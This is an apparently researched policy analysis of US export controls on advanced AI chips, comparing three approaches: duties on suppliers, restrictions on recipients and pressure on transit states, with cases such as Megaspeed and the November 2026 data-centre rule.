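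The case exposed a problem with relying on what suppliers know. A foundry makes chips that its customers design, and the customers tell it what the chips can do. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) red flag for foundries had covered products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI accelerators use. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how a designer could get round this by ordering a chip just below the limit and having another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts could also forbid the foundry to examine the design files, and even with the files it might not be able to work out the chip's performance.

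Under the new rule, issued the same month, BIS instead presumes that any logic chip a foundry makes with an advanced manufacturing process is a restricted data-centre chip, and the foundry needs a licence to ship it anywhere in the world. BIS based the presumption on facts that a customer cannot easily lie about. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can confirm the number of transistors with the company that packages the chip.

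A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is on a BIS list of approved firms or meets the criteria for an "authorised" designer. It can also do so if it or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than a set number of transistors. These exceptions let foundries supply low-risk customers without a licence and give designers a reason to submit to vetting. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline for designers to apply for approved status to 31 December 2026.

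The rule has worked as Calabresi would want in one respect, since TSMC can check a transistor count far more easily than an American official can. But it covers Chinese designers getting their own chips made abroad, not resellers sending finished Nvidia chips to China.

### Supplier duties in the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule extends the same idea to firms that sell chips and servers to data centres. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad gives Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. According to The National Law Review (2026), only four of Nvidia's newer GB300 racks, with 72 chips each, are enough to exceed that limit.

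The seller now has to collect evidence that it lacks this knowledge, whereas under the old approach a seller that heard nothing was usually safe. It must be able to tell BIS how the data centre checks its own customers and whether anyone in China owns or controls them, even indirectly. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

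The seller must also tell the buyer that the buyer will need BIS's permission if it later starts renting that much computing to Chinese companies, as The National Law Review explains. The seller must look past the data centre's direct customers too. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, reads the rule as covering a non-Chinese customer that trains advanced models for a Chinese company, if the seller has reason to know this.

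A seller that ships to an American buyer in one of the five newly controlled countries, such as Malaysia, does not need a licence but must file monthly reports. Each report names the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports could help BIS spot a customer that buys more chips than its data centres can hold. But they cover only sales to exempt American buyers, who are probably less likely than others to divert chips.

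Foundries have fewer ways to overcome the presumption. If a designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country on BIS's lists of concern or one of the five newly controlled countries, the foundry generally needs a licence to ship unless the designer is approved or authorised, and an attestation about transistors is no longer enough.

Suppliers may also be liable for earlier sales. BIS now reads a control from 2023 as having always covered chips bought for data centres where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing. It says firms that broke the control should come forward. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed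 the legislation. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. If a court found that BIS lacked the power without the bill, suppliers would no longer have to investigate who rents the chips they sell.

### Nvidia's own controls

Nvidia already decides for itself whom to refuse. It put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month after American investigators asked for its sales records, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. The timing suggests that the government's interest prompted the ban. Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026. In November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no.

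Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told American officials its hardware partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they had. If that is right, Nvidia either did not know or did not report what its direct customers had sold to a company under investigation. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a real effort to prevent leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

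Nvidia tightened its rules in late November 2026. It will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that shows where their chips are, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. It will also inspect customers' sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to both the board and the chief executive. But Nvidia has not said what will happen to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia adopted these measures voluntarily while Congress was preparing to impose mandatory ones.

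### Bills in Congress

Three bills on chips and chip-making equipment were close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to put them in the annual defence bill, and that the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century.

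The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check on advanced chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's technical staff privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it has decided to require tracking software for some customers, which weakens the industry's objection.

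The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its rivals from selling chips as good as its Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act covers Dutch and Japanese suppliers of chip-making equipment. American officials would first negotiate with their governments and then apply American controls to the suppliers directly.

These bills set out what suppliers may sell and what checks must accompany the sales, but they do not appear to change who is liable when a reseller diverts a chip. Burnham wants Congress to require sellers to examine their customers before selling chips within the United States. Export rules apply when goods leave the country, so a smuggler's agent can buy chips domestically without a licence. Prosecutors say the network in the Alan Hao Hsu case used false buyers and American warehouses where workers relabelled the chips, so a duty on domestic sellers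 might have exposed it sooner.

### Fines and profits

BIS has not punished any major AI chip supplier as a warning to others. Morrison Foerster's January 2026 review of recent enforcement describes settlements with two large companies, neither of which designs or makes AI chips. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to a $95 million penalty and forfeited another $45 million for sales to a Chinese organisation on the Entity List. A European company paid $1.5 million over chip-making equipment. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the chip found in Huawei's processor.

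Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. At that rate, Cadence's $140 million equals about five days of those sales.

The law allows larger fines. The highest civil penalty is generally twice the value of the sale. Nvidia keeps roughly 70% of the price of what it sells after the cost of making it, while Super Micro kept about 11% in its 2025 fiscal year. Suppose the law made a supplier pay the maximum whenever someone diverted its chips, and that investigators found out about a quarter of the time, which is Epoch's central guess at the share of smuggling that comes to light. For $100 of chips that the supplier is certain will go to China:

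| | Nvidia | Server builder |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the sale | $70 | $11 |
| Average penalty (25% of $200) | $50 | $50 |
| Result | $20 gain | $39 loss |

The largest fine available would deter a server builder but might not deter Nvidia. Investigators would have to detect 35% of diversions before Nvidia lost money on a diverted sale. The chance of a fine is much lower than 25%, because the authorities can learn of a diversion without being able to show that the supplier knew about it.

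The calculation leaves out the risk that executives go to prison or that BIS bars a company from exporting altogether. An export ban would cost Nvidia far more than any fine. When chips are scarce, refusing a customer also costs Nvidia less than the table shows, because it can sell the same chips to someone else. This favours stricter duties on suppliers, since turning away a doubtful buyer during a shortage does little to reduce lawful trade.

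### Objections

Suppliers could have investigated the buyers behind most of the alleged smuggling, because two companies account for 89% of the computing power on Epoch's list of cases and both bought on a large enough scale. A supplier can also write conditions into its contracts, such as a right to audit the buyer and to end the contract if the buyer refuses. It has the most power over buyers who want to order again. Critics of supplier liability say that a supplier cannot trace chips past the second buyer, and for small quantities they are largely right. If a reseller passes on a few dozen chips from an order of several hundred, no check on the original order would show it.

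Smugglers can also forge paperwork, so Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as having low effectiveness. They rate thorough checks on the customer's ownership and business somewhat higher, and suggest that independent auditors accredited by BIS could confirm that suppliers have done them. Evidence from someone other than the customer, such as a site visit or an electricity company's record of the site's power supply, is harder to fake. The failed Thai order shows that forged papers do not always work.

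The Super Micro case is harder for supporters of supplier liability, because the people accused of deceiving the compliance staff included a director. But the case also suggests a problem with making liability depend on knowledge. If a company can present itself as the victim of its own senior staff, it has less reason to supervise them. It would have a strong reason to supervise them if it were liable for diversions regardless of what its compliance department knew.

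Such a rule is called strict liability, and its main danger is that it would stop lawful sales. A supplier bears the penalty if a sale goes wrong but shares the benefit of a good sale with the buyer and the buyer's customers, so it may refuse to sell to whole countries. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. If the report is accurate, honest data centres lost their supply along with dishonest ones. The foundry rule has a similar effect in Israel, where chip designers cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, as Holland & Knight notes.

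A presumption that suppliers can overcome does less damage to lawful trade than strict liability, because a supplier that carries out the required checks is not liable if a customer deceives it and can keep selling to customers that pass. How much lawful trade survives depends on how clear the checks are and how quickly BIS approves applications, so the agency's shortage of staff remains a problem.

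The industry's broader complaint is that strict rules help foreign competitors. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2025) told BIS that the AI Diffusion Rule was based on poor data and risked "undermining U.S. leadership". That rule would have covered most of the world, but supplier duties can be much narrower. BIS also argues that it is very hard to make chips above its limits without American technology, so most rivals would face the same rules. Huawei is the main exception, and in May 2025 BIS warned that dealing in certain Chinese AI chips would probably break American export rules too.

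American server builders face a more immediate threat of losing buyers to foreign rivals than Nvidia does. Taiwanese companies such as Gigabyte and Asus sell similar machines, and American prosecutors have less power over them. Gigabyte has confirmed that servers found at a data centre in Shanghai had first gone to a customer in Malaysia. If Washington targeted only Super Micro and Dell, buyers trying to evade the controls could move to Taiwanese suppliers. A legal obligation on Nvidia would avoid this, because all these companies need its chips.

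## The case for targeting recipients

The case for targeting recipients is that the harm depends on who uses a chip, while duties on suppliers burden every sale to catch a few bad ones. Washington worries about an H200 in a Chinese weapons laboratory, but not about the same chip in a Malaysian bank. The dangers that the Bureau of Industry and Security cited to justify the November 2026 rule are all things a user might do, such as designing better weapons, disrupting computer networks or stealing algorithms. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief by Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, recounts a June 2026 New York Times report that the Chinese army had tried to buy Nvidia chips for units that develop nuclear weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

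If a government can identify exactly who must not have the chips, it can avoid restricting almost everyone else, whereas the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted buyers much more widely. A rule about recipients also applies whatever route the chips take. A smuggler who starts shipping through India instead of Malaysia escapes a rule about Malaysia, but still breaks a rule against supplying the final customer.

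The hard part is defining the forbidden recipient. The United States has defined recipients by name, by ownership and by the location of a company's headquarters, and some buyers have evaded each definition.

### Naming the recipient

The Entity List names forbidden recipients one by one. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and Treasury departments decides whom to add, and a listing restricts everything subject to the EAR, which covers far more than chips.

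The leaders of a listed company can continue its business through a new one. The United States listed Sugon, a Chinese server maker with military ties, in 2019. Sugon's leaders then formed Nettrix, which used Sugon's technology and kept doing business with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft, according to New York Times findings reported in TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. BIS did not list Nettrix until March 2025.

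The cloud company Inspur did not need a new business, because BIS listed the parent in 2023 but not its subsidiaries. Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export restrictions list* that suppliers were unsure whether they could still sell to the subsidiaries. One subsidiary moved its registered address about two kilometres away from the parent's. BIS added six of the subsidiaries two years after listing the parent.

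This delay can matter a great deal. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, found that before BIS listed Haucore, an Inspur subsidiary, it was buying advanced Western components and selling finished products to Chinese defence organisations. In 2021 Haucore supplied a laser diode to an institute of the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons, which was already on the Entity List.

### Following the ownership

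Inspur's subsidiaries could keep buying because a listing covered only the named firm and branches that were not legally separate from it. A legally separate company was not restricted unless it was acting as a front, according to JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications*. Even a listed Chinese firm's sales office in Malaysia was not restricted unless the seller had information that the goods were meant for the Chinese firm, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*.

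BIS tried to fix this on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates*. BIS no longer had to find and name each subsidiary, and sellers had to find out who owned their customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year on 10 November 2025, after less than six weeks in force. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company can again buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not named, so long as the subsidiary really is a separate business and no other rule covers the goods.

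Even when in force, a 50% test has limits. It would cover a wholly owned Inspur subsidiary, but not a company like Nettrix if the executives held the shares themselves, or a company in which a listed firm held 49%. The rule also depends on ownership records, which may be out of date or name a nominee who holds shares for someone else.

### Following the headquarters

For advanced AI chips, BIS already had a broader test that does not depend on a list. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply these chips to any entity whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The requirement covers even Chinese companies that BIS has never heard of, so a buyer cannot avoid it by changing its name.

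The drawback of this breadth is that it treats a Chinese online shop the same as a Chinese missile institute. Defenders can answer that any Chinese company might pass the chips to the army, and that BIS cannot check what happens to them inside China.

This licence requirement nearly disappeared by accident. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the requirement for the most powerful chips from the section on forbidden users into a new worldwide licence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned that rule in May 2025, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026), issued on 31 May 2026, stated that it had applied throughout.

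Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries bought in the meantime. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the purchases may have included Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Burnham argues that Commerce had in effect partly suspended its own controls. BIS denies that the requirement ever lapsed, but the same guidance lets genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they have already installed until further notice. Burnham wants Commerce to start revoking that access. His criticism is fair on this point, since firms that bought chips without the required licence have lost nothing so far.

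A company's ultimate parent can also be hard to identify. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that BIS has never settled whether a firm can have more than one. The rule covers a joint venture owned equally by a Singaporean and a Chinese company if both count as ultimate parents, but may not if only the Singaporean company does.

Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* notes that the knowledge requirement applies here too. A Malaysian broker with Malaysian owners can therefore buy in its own name and deceive the seller. Checking where the customer's parent company is based will not expose this, because the customer is Malaysian.

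### Renting instead of buying

All these rules concern who receives the chips, and a company that rents computing power receives none. BIS advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). These opinions predate the chip controls, and they became very valuable to Chinese companies after 2022.

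Data-centre firms in Southeast Asia bought AI chips and rented them out. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a National Law Review commentary on the November 2026 rule, notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all became regular top-ten importers of these chips. Smuggling probably accounts for some of those imports, but the commentary suggests there was little reason to smuggle when renting appeared to be legal.

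Alibaba's arrangement with Megaspeed began in 2022, before the first controls, when Nvidia introduced Alibaba to the businesswoman Alice Huang, according to The Information, as cited in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Huang's cloud business was to rent Alibaba Nvidia hardware belonging to a firm that became Megaspeed. Washington allowed such deals for years. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, were training AI models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that this training had grown steadily since April, when the United States restricted sales of the H20 chip.

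For an AI developer, renting chips is almost as good as owning them, because a model trained in Malaysia can be copied to Beijing in hours. A rule that stops Chinese companies from buying 10,000 H100s but lets them rent 10,000 does very little to limit what they can do with the chips.

### The data-centre control

The November 2026 rule therefore covers the use of the chips. Its licence threshold for renting to Chinese companies, 12,000,000 TPP (about 750 H100s), applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, including American-owned ones.

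It takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s to exceed the threshold. The threshold is less than half the 26,900,000 TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive in a year without a licence, and WilmerHale calls it "notably low".

An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing its chips among linked data centres, because BIS adds up their computing power. Sites count as linked if their network connections let them share resources and work as one, not merely because one company owns them. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, giving it 7,000 chips without any operator exceeding the limit. It could not easily train one large model on them, however, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

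The control continues to apply after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, which needs a licence even though no chip has moved. National Law Review (2026) points out that this can bring chips already installed under a new requirement. This is an improvement on the Entity List, which mainly affects a firm's future purchases.

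Data centres that were already renting this much to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The law firm AnJie Broad stresses in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that operators must have the licence by then, not merely have applied for it. BIS reviews each application individually, so an honest operator whose application is still pending on that date would have to cut off its customers or risk a violation.

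The control does not apply if the data centre provides computing only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content to users, as a shopping site or a video app does. BIS reasons that recommender systems do not threaten national security in the same way. Systems that generate new text, images or software do not qualify. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

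The exemption is sensible in principle, because it applies the idea behind the case for targeting recipients, that only harmful uses deserve control. It is harder to apply, because the same chip can rank videos by day and train a language model at night, so the operator has to know what its customer is running. The text is also inconsistent. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule's introduction gives data centres serving recommender systems only 90 days before they too need a licence.

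AnJie Broad finds another ambiguity in the threshold. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one site, each has access to 1,600,000 TPP and together they have 16,000,000. The site needs a licence if BIS counts all its Chinese customers together but not if it counts each one separately, and the text is unclear on which method applies.

The rule does not cover rental inside the United States, since chips in an American data centre have never left the country. A Chinese company that loses its capacity in Malaysia could try to rent the same kind of chips in Texas, though American officials could at least subpoena the operator there.

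### Whether rental was already illegal

BIS calls the data-centre control a "logical extension" of existing rules. It claims that the 2023 rule already covered a Chinese company remotely using more than half of a data centre, because the rule's wording applies to chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in China.

The wording can have this meaning, since it is possible to buy a machine for someone who will only ever log in to it. But the 2023 rule did not mention renting, and BIS had twice advised that providing computing power was not an export. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act, a House bill that the Senate has yet to pass, also weakens the agency's reading.

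Nvidia had set the same limit before the rule came out, saying it would not sell to customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to CNBC's reporting in Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. So BIS's reading may not have surprised the whole industry, though this does not show that anyone understood the rule that way in 2023.

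The two tests catch different data centres, as these invented examples show:

| H100s at the data centre | H100s rented to one Chinese company | 2023 rule as BIS reads it (more than 50%) | November 2026 control (more than 12,000,000 TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| 2,000 | 800 | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

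The 2023 rule on its own would let a very large data centre rent tens of thousands of chips to a Chinese company, as long as other customers used more. The new threshold prevents this, so it adds a good deal even if BIS is right about what was already illegal. If BIS is wrong, operators that relied on its earlier advice broke no law, and those that accept its invitation to report themselves may be disclosing conduct that was lawful at the time.

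### The listing of Megaspeed

The November 2026 blacklisting covered Megaspeed International, its owner Swiftdata, and five other companies in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Four of the five are linked to Megaspeed: Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). The fifth is Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that holds the pledge over Speedmatrix's equipment.

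BIS's stated reason was a "significant risk" that the firms were diverting advanced chips or would do so. That standard is much lower than a criminal court's, and the listing does not establish that any of them broke the law. BIS published no evidence about Apex in particular. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and has promised to challenge the listing. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports, citing a person familiar with the deal, that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity, taking their assets as security. The same person said such prepayments are common. If so, the deal is evidence that Alibaba was a large customer, which nobody disputes, but it is little evidence of where any chips went.

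Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, BIS had to name the companies individually. Under the rule, listing Swiftdata would have covered every company in which it held at least half the shares. Without it, Megaspeed's owners could set up another subsidiary that is not on the list. The new licence requirement for five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, would still restrict that subsidiary's purchases there.

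Critics mainly complained that the listing came late, 17 months after Nvidia's own ban on sales to Megaspeed. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had supported a listing for months. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid escalating tensions with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, which summarises South China Morning Post reporting. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that BIS had not added anyone to the list since October 2025. Targeting recipients requires a decision about each one, so its speed depends on officials who may have other reasons to wait.

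Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also doubts the listing's reach because it leaves out the usual footnote that extends a listing to foreign-made goods containing American technology. BIS disagrees. A spokesman told Gulf News (*Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*) that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever the chip was made.

A late listing can still do some good. Megaspeed now needs a licence for everything subject to the EAR, including the parts and replacements that Nvidia was still allowed to send. If it cannot replace broken accelerators, its data centres will gradually lose capacity. But the listing does not bring back chips that have already gone to China, if any have.

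### Buyers inside China

An American listing has much less force inside China, where buying and selling these chips is legal. Chinese universities publish many of their purchases, and Reuters has reviewed the records. In January 2024 it found more than 100 tenders in which state bodies had bought A100s, mostly in small numbers, according to The Straits Times' *China’s military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban*. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which was under American export restrictions, had bought six. In April Reuters found ten Chinese institutions that had received restricted chips in Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte servers, according to The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*. All 11 sellers were little-known Chinese retailers.

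Those early records do not prove that anyone broke American law. Nvidia said that the products in the second review had been on general sale before the restrictions, and Reuters could not tell whether the retailers were selling old stock.

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers* reports that the United States put Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, on the Entity List in 2001. In October 2026 the university's management school bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000. In January its cybersecurity school had signed two seven-month contracts for the use of servers with eight H200s each, according to Outlook India. Together the contracts cost 882,700 yuan, almost the same as the two chips, and gave the university the use of at least sixteen.

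Reuters could not establish where any of these chips came from. BIS began allowing some H200 sales to China in 2026, so the two H200s that the university bought may have entered the country legally for another customer. American law would still have required a licence to resell them to a listed university, but a Chinese retailer has little reason to comply. The university was able to buy one of Nvidia's better chips from a retailer despite having been on the list for 25 years.

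Those who favour targeting recipients can reasonably reply that nobody expected the controls to stop every chip. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Reuters in 2024 that their main purpose is "to throw sand in the gears" by making large clusters difficult to build. The university's two H200s are far too few for a large cluster, and they cost about $61,500 each, while Earthmade allegedly paid about $35,000 per H100 with the server included. Some of the difference is probably the cost of getting round the controls, although the H200 is a better chip and small orders cost more per chip. Tender records are a poor guide to the larger trade, though, because private companies do not have to publish their tenders.

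The United States also has more power over the biggest recipients than over the universities. Alibaba does business around the world and is fighting its listing. Data centres in Malaysia or Thailand need Nvidia's next generation of chips, and the November 2026 rule has already affected them. CNBC reported that within days of the rule's announcement, chip sellers told specialist cloud companies to drop their Chinese customers if they wanted more chips. Some sellers were seeking new buyers for chips intended for data centres that would have served Chinese companies.

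This warning went further than the law by covering even cloud companies that rented only part of their capacity to Chinese firms. A rule about recipients is supposed to spare harmless users, but a seller that has to prove what it did not know will find it easier to refuse all customers of one nationality. The warning also shows that rules about recipients take effect largely through suppliers, because companies like Nvidia have to refuse the buyers that the government has barred.

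### China's own limits

The Chinese government restricts many of the same recipients. In August 2025 regulators told Chinese companies to stop placing new orders for Nvidia's AI chips. By November 2025 new data centres that had received any state money had to use Chinese chips, and regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in its new data centres, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*, which cites a report by The Information. ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips that year than any other Chinese company. Beijing has described Nvidia's chips as a possible security risk and also wants to reduce the country's dependence on American technology.

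These limits continued after Washington began to license the H200. Two people familiar with the matter, quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), said about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed chips to China and has not explained why.

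Beijing is for now keeping out the chips in Hong Kong. Measured by TPP, they hold nearly as much computing power as Epoch's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. American officials cannot rely on Beijing to maintain this block, because the Chinese government could approve the imports at any time.

Beijing's limits also make the data-centre control more important. A Chinese company that may not install Nvidia chips in a new data centre at home has a stronger reason to rent them abroad, where that restriction does not apply. Renting was the easiest way for ByteDance and Alibaba to use Nvidia's best chips, and BIS is now trying to close that route.

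## The case for targeting transit states

The United States can forbid a sale or blacklist a recipient, but only the country where the chips are can search a warehouse, seize a shipment or arrest a broker there. Targeting transit states is a way to get them to use those powers. Smugglers also cannot replace transit routes as easily as front companies, which they can set up in days, because the servers still have to pass through a port or airport that some government polices.

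On 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone at the country's main airport and seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the papers described the servers as electric components. They were being shipped from one Asian country to another without the permit that Malaysian law requires. Customs officials believe the same syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June, when officers seized 72 servers at the airport. A supplier's checks on the first buyer could have missed both shipments.

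Assuming eight chips per server, the seizures totaled 816 chips, less than 0.2% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025.

Washington also has leverage over transit states because they want the chips. In the first half of 2026 Malaysia approved data-centre investments worth RM95.8 billion (about $23 billion), or 43.9% of all the investment it approved, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The share was 0.4% in 2021. The Associated Press says Malaysia introduced its permit requirement under American pressure, so this leverage has already produced at least one law.

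Destination controls can also catch buyers that an ownership test misses. Company-1 in the Super Micro case allegedly placed its orders in its own name. If it is in one of the five countries that the November 2026 rule covers, American officials would now have to approve such orders, and they could ask why a firm with no room for the servers wanted them.

### Caps for most of the world

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided all countries into three tiers (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). Tier 1 was the United States and 18 favoured countries, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China. BIS would normally refuse licences for Tier 3 countries. Every other country was in Tier 2, so Malaysia and Singapore were in the same group as India, Poland and Switzerland.

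Each Tier 2 country had a cap on the computing power it could import over a set period:

790,000,000 TPP ÷ 16,000 ≈ 49,400 H100s

BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave the United States certain assurances could double its cap to nearly 100,000 H100s. Small orders sent directly to the customer needed no licence. Large cloud companies from Tier 1 countries could apply for a separate approval to build data centres in Tier 2 countries, but could put no more than 7% of their total AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country and no more than 25% in all of them together.

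A cap on a country's chip imports limits leakage even if officials cannot tell honest buyers from dishonest ones, because a country cannot leak more chips than it receives. The 136,000 processors that Bloomberg traced to Megaspeed are more than even a doubled cap would have allowed into a single country, although the company had data centres in several countries.

But a cap also restricts honest buyers. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 50,000 would draw about 70 megawatts. The Straits Times puts Malaysia's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, 20 times as much. Not all of that capacity is for AI, and the big American cloud companies would have had their own allowances, but local firms would have had to compete for a small quota.

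Morrison Foerster reports that the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. A policy that presses more than a hundred governments at once gives them a shared reason to object. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

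### A licence for five countries

The November 2026 rule applies its new destination licence only to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" for all five. WilmerHale points out that the licence applies to the chips and servers regardless of how the buyer intends to use them. A Malaysian hospital needs one just as a cloud company with Chinese customers does.

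A buyer is exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

BIS judges each application individually. It considers the effect on American security, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to The National Law Review. A government that improves its controls can therefore help its companies get chips, although the rule offers no fixed reward like the doubled cap of the Diffusion Rule.

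The rule also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the American export control system. BIS could also blacklist the foreign firms and people involved or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions could hurt exporters who have nothing to do with chips, which makes the threat both powerful and easy to resent. It is unclear when a government "tolerates" evasion, since one that keeps no record of who imports chips may not know about it.

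| | AI Diffusion Rule | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|
| Countries it targets | All except 18 favoured countries and those already under embargo | Five, with power to add more |
| Limit on quantity | About 50,000 H100s per country, or 100,000 with assurances | No fixed cap |
| Licence decisions | Normally approve up to the cap, then refuse | Case by case |
| Main exemptions | Small direct orders; approved data-centre companies | Buyers with American headquarters or parents |
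| What happened | Never enforced | In force since 19 November 2026 |

These governments may not know whom to bargain with. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue it. The Commerce Department still decides on licences, although officials elsewhere wrote the terms.

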